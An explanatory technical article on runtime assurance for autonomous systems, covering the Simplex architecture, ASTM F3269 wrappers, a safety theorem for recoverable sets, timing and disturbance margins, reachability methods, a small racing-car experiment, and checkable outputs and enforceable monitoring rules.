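# Which autonomous systems can be made safe by runtime assurance

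## What is runtime assurance, and what problem does it solve?

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a method of keeping a system safe while it runs. A small amount of verified code, the wrapper, monitors a component whose correctness nobody can show to the required level, and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. The unverified component is often a neural network, but it can also be a commercial autopilot that comes without source code, or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) classifies Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive when its pilot does not, as an RTA system with the pilot as the unverified component.

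The need for such a method comes from certification. A regulator has to approve a passenger aircraft before anyone flies in it, based on evidence that the developers have gathered. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four terms that people in the field tend to conflate. Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. Assurance is the confidence that the evidence justifies. Certification is the judgement that the system conforms to the standards for its class.

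Nearly all of this depends on having requirements. Under DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, developers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those statements, and test it against them. The first edition of *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, published in 2017 by the standards body ASTM International, lists what is hard to produce for complex functions: the requirements, the tracing, the test cases, and proof that the software contains no functions beyond those required.

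A neural network fails at the first item because its developers do not write down which output belongs to which input. They collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, also means little, because a single input runs through almost all of the code. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* that existing software practices do not consider the data-driven learning side of machine learning. Networks that keep learning in service make the problem worse, because their adaptations can weaken the original safety case, as the FAA warns in a passage in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

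Testing alone is an impractical way to show that the worst failures are rare enough. For commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues give the threshold for such failures as a probability of one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, and the count would arguably restart every time the developers retrained the network. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) calls exhaustive offline testing impossible for software of this kind. Mathematical proof does a little better. Researchers have produced some provably safe network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

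Still, engineers can often state exactly what the system must never do, such as leave a fenced area, even when they cannot say what the network should do from moment to moment. RTA enforces such requirements directly during operation, so engineers can argue that the system is safe without proving anything about the network.

### The parts of a wrapper, through one control cycle

ASTM's current edition, F3269-21, dates from 2021 and has a slightly different title, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. It describes four verified components surrounding an unverified one, which ASTM calls the "Complex Function".

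| Part of the wrapper | Name in F3269-21 | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Input Manager | Takes in trusted and untrusted data, validates it, and passes on only data that the other parts can rely on |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Continuously evaluates the unverified function, the system around it, or both, and selects which source has control |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Sends the output of the selected source, and no other, to the rest of the system |
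| Fallback | Recovery Function | Generates outputs intended to keep the system in a safe state |

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, divides the wrapper in the same way but uses different names. It gives the input checks one extra job, which is to make sure that each input reaches the function it is meant for.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a neural network steers a drone inside a fence using camera images. The drone is 9 metres from the fence and flying straight towards it at 8 metres per second. It can speed up or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, and the wrapper runs ten times a second.

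The cycle begins with the input checks. Satellite positioning gives one estimate of the drone's movement, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration, give another. If the two agree under a known model of how the drone moves (ASTM calls this dynamic consistency), position and speed go on to the monitor. Nobody has a way to validate the camera images, so only the network uses them.

Now the network commands full acceleration towards the fence. The monitor calculates that after a tenth of a second the drone would have covered 0.82 metres and reached 8.4 metres per second. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so the drone would then need 8.4² / 8 = 8.82 metres to stop. The command fails the check because the drone would have only 8.18 metres left.

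So the switch drops the network's command and connects the fallback, which brakes as hard as it can. At the end of the cycle the drone is 8.22 metres from the fence and needs 7.22 metres to stop. If the network had commanded the drone to hold its speed, the drone would have had 8.2 metres left and needed 8 to stop, and the switch would have let the command through.

Hobbs and colleagues give this procedure in general form. The monitor computes the next state F(x, u) from the current state x and the desired command u. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor passes u through; otherwise it applies the fallback. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor therefore enforces a boundary well inside the fence, which moves inwards as the drone flies faster.

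A real wrapper would step in earlier than this one to allow for wind and for delays in the sensors, monitor and motors. ASTM has designers derive a trigger threshold from the hard limit, and its 2017 edition explained how the delays affect that threshold. Designers must also decide when to return control to the network. An "unlatched" wrapper returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, while a "latched" one keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time on the recovery path or a human operator's decision.

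### Watching is not enough

Much of the literature uses "runtime monitoring", "runtime verification" and "runtime assurance" interchangeably, but Brat and Pai distinguish runtime assurance from the other two. They define runtime monitoring as observing a running system, and treat runtime verification as more or less the same thing. Runtime assurance adds at least one function that the monitoring triggers, such as recovery, failover, shutdown or a warning alarm. A drone with only a monitor would record that it had crossed its geofence but trigger no response.

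The alarm doesn't fit easily in that list. Brat and Pai call it RTA "in effect" when a GPS receiver compares redundant satellite measurements and alerts the crew to a faulty signal. Hobbs and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the critical feature is the ability to alter an unsafe command. The stricter definition seems better when the aim is to do without proof about the unverified function. An alarm changes nothing until somebody reacts to it, so the safety argument depends on a person reacting in time, which nobody has verified either.

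### Replacing a command or trimming it

The drone's wrapper above is a switch. It replaced the network's command to accelerate with full braking. The drone could instead have accelerated at about 0.97 metres per second squared and still ended the cycle with just enough room to stop. A wrapper that finds this value and sends it in place of the 4 that the network requested is a filter, which changes the command as little as safety allows.

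Hobbs and colleagues call the usual version active set invariance filtering. In each cycle, the wrapper solves a small optimisation problem to find the command u closest to the desired command u_des, among those the hardware can carry out. It minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to "barrier constraints" of the form a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0, which exclude commands that would carry the state x out of the recoverable set. If the desired command already satisfies these constraints, the wrapper passes it through unchanged.

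Filters exist because switching between controllers can be abrupt. Near the boundary, a switch may flip back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chatter. Chatter can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment on board, and passengers notice when a car can intervene only by braking hard. Designers can soften these effects, for instance by blending the two controllers' commands as the system nears the boundary. A filter's output is smooth by design, but a filter needs the derivatives of the system's equations of motion and generally more computing power.

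The optimisation routine makes flight smoother, but it adds verification work as well as processor time. The routine is inside the wrapper, so somebody has to verify it, whereas the drone's switch needs only one inequality and one fixed braking command.

### From factory upgrades to an aviation standard

Switching designs go back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. They wanted to let operators replace control software while the plant was running, a goal that had little to do with autonomy. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise both yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs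 had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought down the whole process.

The standard protection against failure, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help with this because copies share their design errors. Voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If a minority of the computers is upgraded, the old majority outvotes every improvement, but if the majority is upgraded, a single bug in the new version brings the system down. Their solution was to let the redundant components behave differently, as long as each meets the same stated requirements. They also divided those requirements into safety specifications, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, and performance specifications such as response time. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues,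 1998) demonstrated the architecture on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha later summarized the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), he illustrates it with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have formally verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify. They run the fast program first, but it can access the list only through a verified object that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a single pass through the list checks whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that the fast program could be replaced by a human.

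Control is harder to check than sorting, because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to accept the complex controller's command as long as the resulting state is within the range where the simple controller can keep the system stable. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

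The name also came from aviation. Clark and colleagues credit Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin with the original concept of "Run Time Assurance", a mechanism similar to Simplex for introducing advanced flight control functions. ASTM's 2017 standard covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 revision was still written with them in mind, but ASTM now says it may also suit aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems, and the revision allows a human to serve as either the unverified function or the fallback. ASTM claims that, among other benefits, the revision lets developers upgrade the complex function after initial certification with few changes to the approval, which is close to what the line manager needed in 1995.

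### Where the burden of proof goes

That benefit follows from the way the method divides the work. Since the safety argument does not depend on how the unverified function works inside, Hobbs and colleagues point out, verification gets no harder as the function grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the function changes. (Whether a wrapper should excuse developers from assuring the function at all is a matter on which ASTM and NASA's recommendations differ.)

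RTA still requires proof. Clark and colleagues describe it as shifting the burden of analysis and testing onto the more provable mechanism, so it depends on such a mechanism existing. Brat and Pai require the RTA scheme to be highly trusted, less complex than the system it observes, and simpler to specify and validate. ASTM notes that its architecture may not fit every use.

Whether runtime assurance suits an application therefore depends on whether the wrapper is easier to prove than the function inside. The drone's wrapper clearly is, given trustworthy sensors, because the check needs only a position, a speed, a braking rate and one line of arithmetic. Clark and colleagues also wanted a certified bounding algorithm for driverless cars, with absolute guarantees of safety on city streets. If that algorithm had to pick out pedestrians from camera images, it would probably need its own neural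 network, and proving the wrapper would then be about as hard as proving the function inside.

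## What must be true for the safety argument to hold?

The safety argument for a wrapper rests on one theorem, whose proof takes a paragraph. The hard part is showing that the theorem's premises hold for a real machine subject to wind, late sensor readings and imperfect brakes.

The theorem concerns two sets of states, where a state of the drone in the last section is its position together with its speed. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit, so a drone one metre inside the fence belongs to it at any speed. The recoverable set is the smaller one that the monitor enforces, and it leaves out every state from which the fallback could no longer stop the drone in time. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing yet, but no brake will save it. (Terms vary in the literature. Hobbs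 and colleagues use "safe set" for what is here the recoverable set, and "constraint set" for the states that break no limit.)

### The theorem and its proof

As before, x is the current state, u the requested command and F(x, u) the next state. Let b(x) be the fallback's command in state x, and R the recoverable set. The theorem has four premises:

1. Every state in R is safe.
2. If x is in R, then F(x, b(x)) is in R as well.
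3. The system starts in R.
4. In every cycle the wrapper applies u if F(x, u) is in R, and applies b(x) otherwise.

If all four hold, the system never leaves the safe set, whatever commands the unverified function issues.

To prove it, suppose the system is in R when a cycle begins. If the monitor passes the command u, the next state is in R, because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects u, the fallback runs, and the next state is in R by premise 2. Either way, the next cycle also begins in R. Since the system started in R, it is still in R after any number of cycles. Every state in R is safe, so the system is always safe.

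Even a random number generator could steer the drone without ever taking it over the fence, though it would not deliver many parcels.

Control engineers call the property in premise 2 forward invariance. It has no time limit, so the fallback has to end in a state the system can stay in indefinitely. A car can park and a drone can land. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might end with it circling over clear ground. A spacecraft's fallback might end in a safe orbit.

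Premise 3 is easy to overlook. If a human pilot hands control to the network when the drone is 20 metres from the fence and flying towards it at 15 metres per second, the wrapper cannot stop the drone from reaching the fence, even though the network has made no error. The wrapper therefore needs to check the drone's state before it gives the network control.

A system with several safety limits needs a single recoverable set that satisfies all of them. An aircraft may have time to climb clear of the ground or to turn away from a no-fly zone, but not to do both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with a separate monitor and fallback for each limit, which handles the most critical violation first. They point out that an aircraft using this design can cross a geofence while avoiding the ground.

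The theorem also applies to filters, which modify a command instead of replacing it, with one change to premise 2. From every state in R, at least one command that the hardware can carry out must keep the system in R. Otherwise the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution, leaving the filter with no safe command to send.

### What delay, wind and measurement error cost

The theorem assumes that the check and the switch are instantaneous. Suppose instead that they take time, and that a drone faster than the one in the last section is flying straight at the fence at 15 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared.

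If the brakes worked at once, the drone would need 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop.

Now suppose that delays in the sensors, monitor and motors mean the drone starts to slow down 0.3 seconds after it reaches the monitor's boundary. Until then it follows the network's last command, which at worst is full acceleration, also 3 metres per second squared. During the delay the drone covers 15 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 4.635 metres and speeds up to 15.9 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 15.9² / 6 = 42.135 metres. The boundary therefore has to be 46.8 metres from the fence.

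The delay adds 9.3 metres to the drone's stopping distance, twice the distance it covers during the delay. This is because the drone can accelerate as hard as it can brake, so each metre it travels under full acceleration adds another metre of braking.

Wind and measurement error move the boundary further in. The table below uses invented figures for both, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

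| Assumption added | Distance from the fence at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| The brakes work at once | 37.5 m |
| A delay of 0.3 s at steady speed | 42.0 m |
| Full acceleration during the delay | 46.8 m |
| Wind pushing towards the fence at 0.5 m/s² | 56.2 m |
| True speed up to 0.5 m/s above the measured speed | 59.6 m |
| True position up to 2 m closer to the fence than measured | 61.6 m |

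The wind adds slightly more to the distance needed to stop safely than the entire delay did, because it acts against the brakes all the way to a stop and cuts the net braking rate from 3 to 2.5 metres per second squared. A position error adds only its own length. A speed error adds more than it seems to, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A drone crossing a 100-metre field at 15 metres per second would fly about 38 metres under the network's control before the wrapper started to brake. Under the same assumptions, the wrapper would have to reserve only 12.4 metres for stopping if the drone flew at 5 metres per second.

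All of these figures are bounds, and the guarantee holds only if the real values stay within them. If the wind pushes at 0.8 instead of 0.5, premise 2 is false, and the theorem no longer applies to this drone. Hobbs and colleagues concede that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their models exactly. They therefore add a disturbance w to the model, limited to a stated range, and require the system to stay in R for every w in that range. They also recommend a buffer inside the boundary and a fallback that brings the system back if something unexpected pushes it out.

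### A version that a computer has checked

Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA prove a version of the theorem that includes the delay in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems). They constructed the proof in PVS, a program that checks each step. In their version, the monitor checks the system at least every τ seconds, and the unverified controller runs freely in between.

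A designer who uses their rule has to prove three things. First, the system starts in a safe state that either passes the monitor's check or satisfies a "handover condition". Second, from any safe state, the system stays safe while the unverified controller runs under monitoring, and the handover condition holds whenever the monitor's check fails. Third, from any state that satisfies the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs. Like R, the handover condition ensures that control passes to the fallback only where the fallback still works.

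The safety proof can cover an unknown controller because physics limits how far an aircraft can go in τ seconds. In each of their examples, Slagel and colleagues assume a maximum speed and leave the controller otherwise unspecified. The phrase "whatever the unverified function does" therefore covers only what the function can do within the vehicle's limits.

In one example, two drones fly towards each other along a street, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. Opening a sideways gap of D metres at an acceleration of A takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which the drones approach each other at up to twice the maximum speed V. If the monitor checks every τ seconds, it must trigger the fallback while the drones are still more than D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)) metres apart. With a gap of 6 metres, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a top speed of 15 metres per second and a check every 0.3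 seconds, the distance is 75 metres. Each additional tenth of a second between checks adds 3 metres.

Another example is an aircraft that cannot stop. Its fallback turns it to face the centre of its permitted airspace and then flies it there. The zone between the monitor's boundary and the edge of the airspace must be as wide as the distance the aircraft flies between two checks plus twice its largest turning radius. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second, has a largest turning radius of 40 metres and is checked every half second, the zone must be 90 metres wide.

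The proofs also revealed requirements that the designers might otherwise have missed. When Slagel and colleagues modelled one drone following another, they could prove safety only after they put an upper limit on τ.

### Finding the recoverable set

Few systems have a recoverable set as simple as that of a drone braking in a straight line. Engineers can either work out the set before the system runs (offline) or test whether individual states belong to it while the system runs (online).

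One offline method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, similar to energy, that falls while the fallback is in control. A system that starts below a chosen value therefore stays below it. If all the states below that value are safe, they form a recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring with friction, whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² always falls under their fallback, and the states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square. At run time, the monitor only has to evaluate V.

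That ellipse covers about 69% of the square. Some states outside it are recoverable too, but we can't prove that with this function, so the wrapper would intervene there unnecessarily. Finding a suitable function is also hard in general. For systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for one automatically, but Hobbs and colleagues say this takes a moderate to high amount of computation.

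Reachability analysis is more direct. It calculates which states the system can reach, or which states can lead to an unsafe one. One offline form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, typically lays a grid over all the states and works backwards from the unsafe ones. It can handle complicated motion and disturbances, but the grid soon becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and eight need 10¹⁶, which would take up ten million gigabytes at one byte per point.

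Online methods avoid mapping the whole set. In each cycle the monitor calculates the state to which the requested command would lead, then simulates the fallback from there for a fixed time. It passes the command if every simulated state is safe and the last one belongs to a small backup set that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still. (Since the monitor checks each simulated path before relying on it, even an unverified program can propose the path, an idea that goes by the name of Black-Box Simplex.)

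The computation needed for a single simulation grows far more slowly with the number of variables than the grid does. When the drone picks up a load, engineers can also update the simulation instead of recalculating the whole set. But online checking is less accurate, because a small error in the model grows as the prediction gets longer, and a simulation that samples separate moments can miss a brief violation between them. Designers can shorten the online simulation by calculating a larger backup set offline.

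Disturbances such as wind make online checking harder because one simulated path covers only one possible disturbance. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan handle this for a pair of drones by calculating a box guaranteed to contain every state the pair could reach under the fallback. For a system with n variables, they get the box from one simulation of a related system with 2n variables, then evaluate the safety condition at each of the box's 2ⁿ corners. Checking the corners is enough because the lowest value of their chosen condition over a box always falls at a corner.

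Llanes and colleagues use two drones, each confined to a vertical plane. The drones have eight variables between them, so the box has 256 corners. On a small onboard computer, computing the box took less than 5 milliseconds and solving the filter's optimisation problem took less than 1, which allowed 100 updates a second. To save time, the team concentrates each search around the point on the predicted path that mattered most in the previous cycle.

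A method that is fast with eight variables may not be fast with twenty. Doubling the variables in the simulation adds little computation, but each new variable also doubles the number of corners on the box, and handling them eventually takes a lot of computation. A group of five drones with four variables each would have a box with more than a million corners. Online methods raise the number of variables that a wrapper can handle, but they don't remove the limit.

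### An experiment on small racing cars

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested an online monitor with F1/10 cars, which are one tenth the size of a real car and carry a laser scanner, a camera and a small computer. The three unverified controllers were a path follower that kept to the centre line of the track, a gap follower that steered for the widest opening, and a neural network that steered from camera images. The network had learned to imitate a path-tracking controller on a track without obstacles.

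The model of the car has four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. Twenty times a second, the monitor calculates a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach if it held the controller's command for one second. It does the same for the opponents' cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes touch a wall, an obstacle or an opponent's boxes, the fallback takes over. The controller gets the car back after 30 acceptable commands in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds.

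The calculation may use 25 of the 50 milliseconds in each cycle. It starts with coarse time steps, then halves them and repeats until the time is nearly used up. Shorter steps give tighter boxes, which cause fewer nuisance interventions. The fallback is a cautious version of the gap follower. It has a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and stops if anything comes within half a metre.

Musau and colleagues measured collisions in a simulator, with five one-minute runs of each combination of controller, speed, number of opponents and presence of obstacles. Converting their percentages back into runs gives these totals:

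| Unverified controller | Runs with a collision, no wrapper | Runs with a collision, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

Overall, runs with a collision fell from 81 in 180 to 22, a large improvement but well short of what the theorem guarantees. Musau and colleagues' tables show more collisions for the gap follower with the wrapper than without it, although they write that its collisions decreased too. With the wrapper, it collided ten times, all at 0.5 metres per second in the set-ups listed with two opponents, where it had no collisions without the wrapper. The paper gives no explanation. Perhaps a car that spends most of its time under a slow fallback gets in the way of faster opponents, but the same problem should then appear in the set-ups with three opponents, and it doesn't.

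This wrapper did not meet the theorem's premises, so its failure doesn't refute the theorem. Musau and colleagues were studying the switching logic, so they used a fallback that, as they state, nobody had verified. The monitor checked whether the car could hold the controller's command for one second without hitting anything, which is a different condition from the one in premise 4. A car can pass that test and still reach a place from which the fallback, which steers its own course, cannot avoid a crash. An opponent who swerves can also make a collision inevitable even if the controller makes no mistake.

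In later runs, Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions by having the monitor look much further ahead. The fallback then had control far more often.

Timing was a smaller problem. On the car's own computer, the calculation took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded its 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03% of cycles. On the laptop that ran the simulations, it exceeded the limit in nearly 3%. Premise 4 must hold in every cycle, but the software ran on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a task will finish.

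Musau and colleagues also measured how uncertainty affects the wrapper, in more than 6,000 further one-minute runs. They widened the range of possible values for the model's parameters and recorded how much of the time the neural network kept control. In one series, the monitor received the car's exact position from the simulator. In the other, it used a particle filter, which represents the car's position as a set of possible positions, and the monitor had to allow for all of them.

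| Uncertainty in the model's parameters | Time under the network, exact position | Time under the network, estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

The decline happened because the boxes grew. As uncertainty rose from zero to 45%, their total area increased about 16-fold with an exact position and about 240-fold with an estimated one, until they touched something in almost every cycle. The two kinds of uncertainty compound each other, much as wind and speed error did for the drone. At 45% with an estimated position, the car is in effect a slow gap follower, with a neural network driving for about one second in every minute.

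### Five conditions on the application

The premises concern the wrapper, but whether anyone can satisfy them depends largely on the application. They lead to five conditions.

1. **A checkable output.** Premise 4 requires the monitor to decide, in every cycle, whether a command leads to a state in R. Somebody therefore has to be able to write down what counts as safe in terms that a short program can evaluate before the command takes effect.

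2. **Trustworthy measurements.** The theorem refers to the true state x, and the monitor only has an estimate of it. Designers can absorb an error of known size by moving the boundary, as with the 2 metres of position error above. They cannot do so when the error has no useful limit, as when a camera system fails to see a pedestrian at all.

3. **A partition.** In the theorem, the unverified function affects the system only through the command u. On a real computer it might also overwrite the monitor's memory, take up so much processor time that the check finishes late, or send commands straight to the motors. Any of these would break premise 4, however carefully engineers had verified the monitor's code.

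4. **A safe fallback.** Premise 2 requires a behaviour that keeps the system safe indefinitely from every state in R. R must also be large enough for the system to do something useful inside it. A drone that needs 61.6 metres to stop safely has no business flying at 15 metres per second in a 50-metre yard.

5. **Failures that the two sides do not share.** The theorem contains no probabilities, because it assumes that the premises always hold. In a real system each of them will occasionally fail, and this matters most when the unverified function is commanding something dangerous. Suppose that the satellite positioning signal is wrong by 50 metres, and that both the network and the monitor rely on it. The network heads for the fence because it has the wrong position, and the monitor lets it continue for the same reason.

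## What makes an output checkable by simple code?

The first of the five conditions, a checkable output, can be met when checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Suppose a neural network proposes a path of 50 waypoints for a drone, and the monitor has a list of 100 known obstacles. The monitor can check whether every waypoint is far enough from every obstacle, which takes 50 × 100 = 5,000 comparisons. A processor that makes a million comparisons a second finishes in 5 milliseconds.

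Finding a good path takes a search. If the drone can choose among three headings at each of the 49 steps between waypoints, there are 3⁴⁹ possible paths, or about 2 × 10²³. Practical planners avoid trying them all by using shortcuts that are hard to verify. The monitor's check doesn't depend on how the network found the path or whether a shorter one exists.

Measuring distances only from the waypoints can miss a collision. If two waypoints are 10 metres apart, an obstacle halfway between them is 5 metres from each. With a required clearance of 3 metres, every comparison passes even though the path runs straight through the obstacle. Measuring from the 49 straight legs between waypoints fixes this, but requires 4,900 slightly longer calculations.

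### Answers that come with evidence

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started the theory of such checkers. Their checker checks one answer at a time and may run the program on other inputs to do so. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) summarizes what the checker must guarantee. With high probability, it must accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and reject the answer if it is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject it.

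Blum and Kannan let the checker be arbitrarily complicated, as long as its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A complicated checker is a poor fit for a wrapper because someone has to verify it. McConnell and colleagues require a simple checker. They also require the program to deliver a witness with each answer, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to check.

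One of their examples amounts to splitting a group of people into two teams so that no two rivals share a team. If the program answers that this is possible, the witness is the split, and the checker confirms that every pair of rivals is on opposite teams. If the program answers that it is impossible, the witness is a ring with an odd number of people, each a rival of the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which would put the last person on the same team as the first, even though they are rivals. The checker only has to count the people in the ring and confirm that each adjacent pair are rivals.

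McConnell's co-authors Mehlhorn and Näher came to this approach because of a bug in their software library, LEDA. The library included a test of whether a network of points and lines can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The algorithm was correct, but a coding mistake made the program reject some networks that can be drawn this way. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, the error was found only after years of intensive use. The repaired program supplies a witness with each answer, so users no longer have to trust the code.

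Generating witnesses can also take much less work than writing a full proof. Namjoshi and Zuck's *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* compares the two for a 1,000-line step of a compiler. The proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year of expert effort, while the code to generate a witness took 200 lines and three person-weeks. Unlike the proof, which covers every possible run, a witness covers only the runs that happen. That is enough for a wrapper that has a fallback for when the check fails.

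Simple code may be able to check only part of an output unless the program that produces it is changed. Sorting, which Sha used to explain the Simplex architecture, is an example. One pass through the sorted list confirms that it is in order, but Namjoshi and Zuck say that confirming it holds the same items as the original list is essentially as hard as sorting. Sha avoided the problem by letting the unverified program rearrange items but not alter them. Namjoshi and Zuck have the program report where each item came from, which a checker can confirm in one more pass. Engineers can likewise restrict what an autonomous system's unverified function can output, or make it send evidence that a checker can confirm.

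Some answers are hard to give evidence for. A program can prove that a network has a route visiting every point exactly once by outputting the route, but it has no equally convenient way to prove that no such route exists. Wrappers avoid this problem because the monitor only needs to check a path that the planner has found. If the planner finds nothing, the fallback takes over, whether or not a path existed.

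A witness may also rest on an assumption that would take the checker too long to test. In a sorted list, two neighbouring numbers, one smaller than 40 and one larger, prove that 40 is missing. Checking them takes two comparisons. But they prove nothing if the list isn't sorted, and confirming that it is would mean reading all of it. Similarly, the drone's path check proves that the path is clear only if the list of obstacles is complete, and its 5,000 comparisons can't reveal a crane that is missing from the list.

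Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify control programs, which never finish and so have no final answer to check. A wrapper avoids this problem by checking each command separately. If every command leaves the system in the recoverable set, the theorem in the last section covers the whole run. Namjoshi and Zuck also leave open how to certify a machine-learning model whose specification is imprecise or incomplete. This problem is harder for a wrapper to avoid, because no checker can help until someone has written down what counts as a safe output.

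### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Writing the rule down isn't always enough. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a step that would break the rule. He was writing about computer security, but he saw no obstacle to using the result in safety-critical systems. He shows that an enforceable rule must meet three requirements:

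1. The monitor can judge each run on its own, without knowing what would have happened in other runs.
2. A violation is final, so nothing that happens later can undo it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists use the term "safety property" for a rule that meets all three. Such a rule requires that something bad never happens. "The drone never comes within 5 metres of a building" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment and the drone cannot undo it by flying away.

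A monitor of Schneider's kind cannot enforce liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. An example is "the drone eventually delivers its parcel". A drone that has hovered over a car park for an hour may still deliver the parcel, so the monitor can never establish that the property has been violated.

The first requirement excludes some rules that people care about. Suppose a car must brake equally early for pedestrians of every skin colour. A single run shows when the car braked for one pedestrian, but not when it would have braked for another. Engineers can test for unequal braking by comparing many runs, but a monitor cannot catch it in traffic.

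Adding a deadline turns the promise about the parcel into a safety property. If the drone must deliver within 20 minutes, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the twentieth minute ends. But it still cannot enforce the rule, because stopping the drone doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule limiting how many seconds a computer user may wait for a resource. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds it into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

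Many of the dangers to a vehicle, including gusts of wind and other people's driving, belong to the second group. A monitor cannot guarantee that a drone stays 5 metres from every other aircraft without an assumption about what those aircraft will do, because a faster one could chase it.

A monitor also cannot control momentum, so a wrapper enforces the stricter rule of staying in the recoverable set. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one, but may also forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything, as with a drone that is never allowed to leave the ground. Nuisance interventions are a milder form of the same problem.

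In Schneider's setting, several monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules at once, because each monitor can only halt the program, and halting never breaks a safety property. This result doesn't carry over so easily to vehicles, because an aircraft's fallback has to take some action, and an action that avoids the ground can break another rule by crossing a geofence.

A fallback can guarantee some good outcomes that a monitor alone cannot. Sha's wrapper guarantees a sorted list because its fallback can sort. A drone's fallback can likewise guarantee that the drone lands. It can't guarantee that a parcel is delivered unless somebody also verifies a fallback that delivers parcels, which would reduce the need for the neural network.

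### Four kinds of check

Monitors for enforceable rules differ in how much information they need. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes one design in which the monitor is built with a description of how the function's output should depend on its input, and another in which it checks the output alone. The second design doesn't need that description, but someone then has to define which outputs are safe, which is difficult, according to the paper, when the monitor doesn't have the inputs that led to them.

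**Range limits.** The simplest check compares the output with fixed limits. A monitor might reject any steering angle beyond 30 degrees. This catches corrupted data and wild outputs, and it needs no sensors. However, it misses every value that is in range but wrong for the situation. A steering angle of 10 degrees turns a car gently at 5 metres per second but makes it skid at 30 metres per second.

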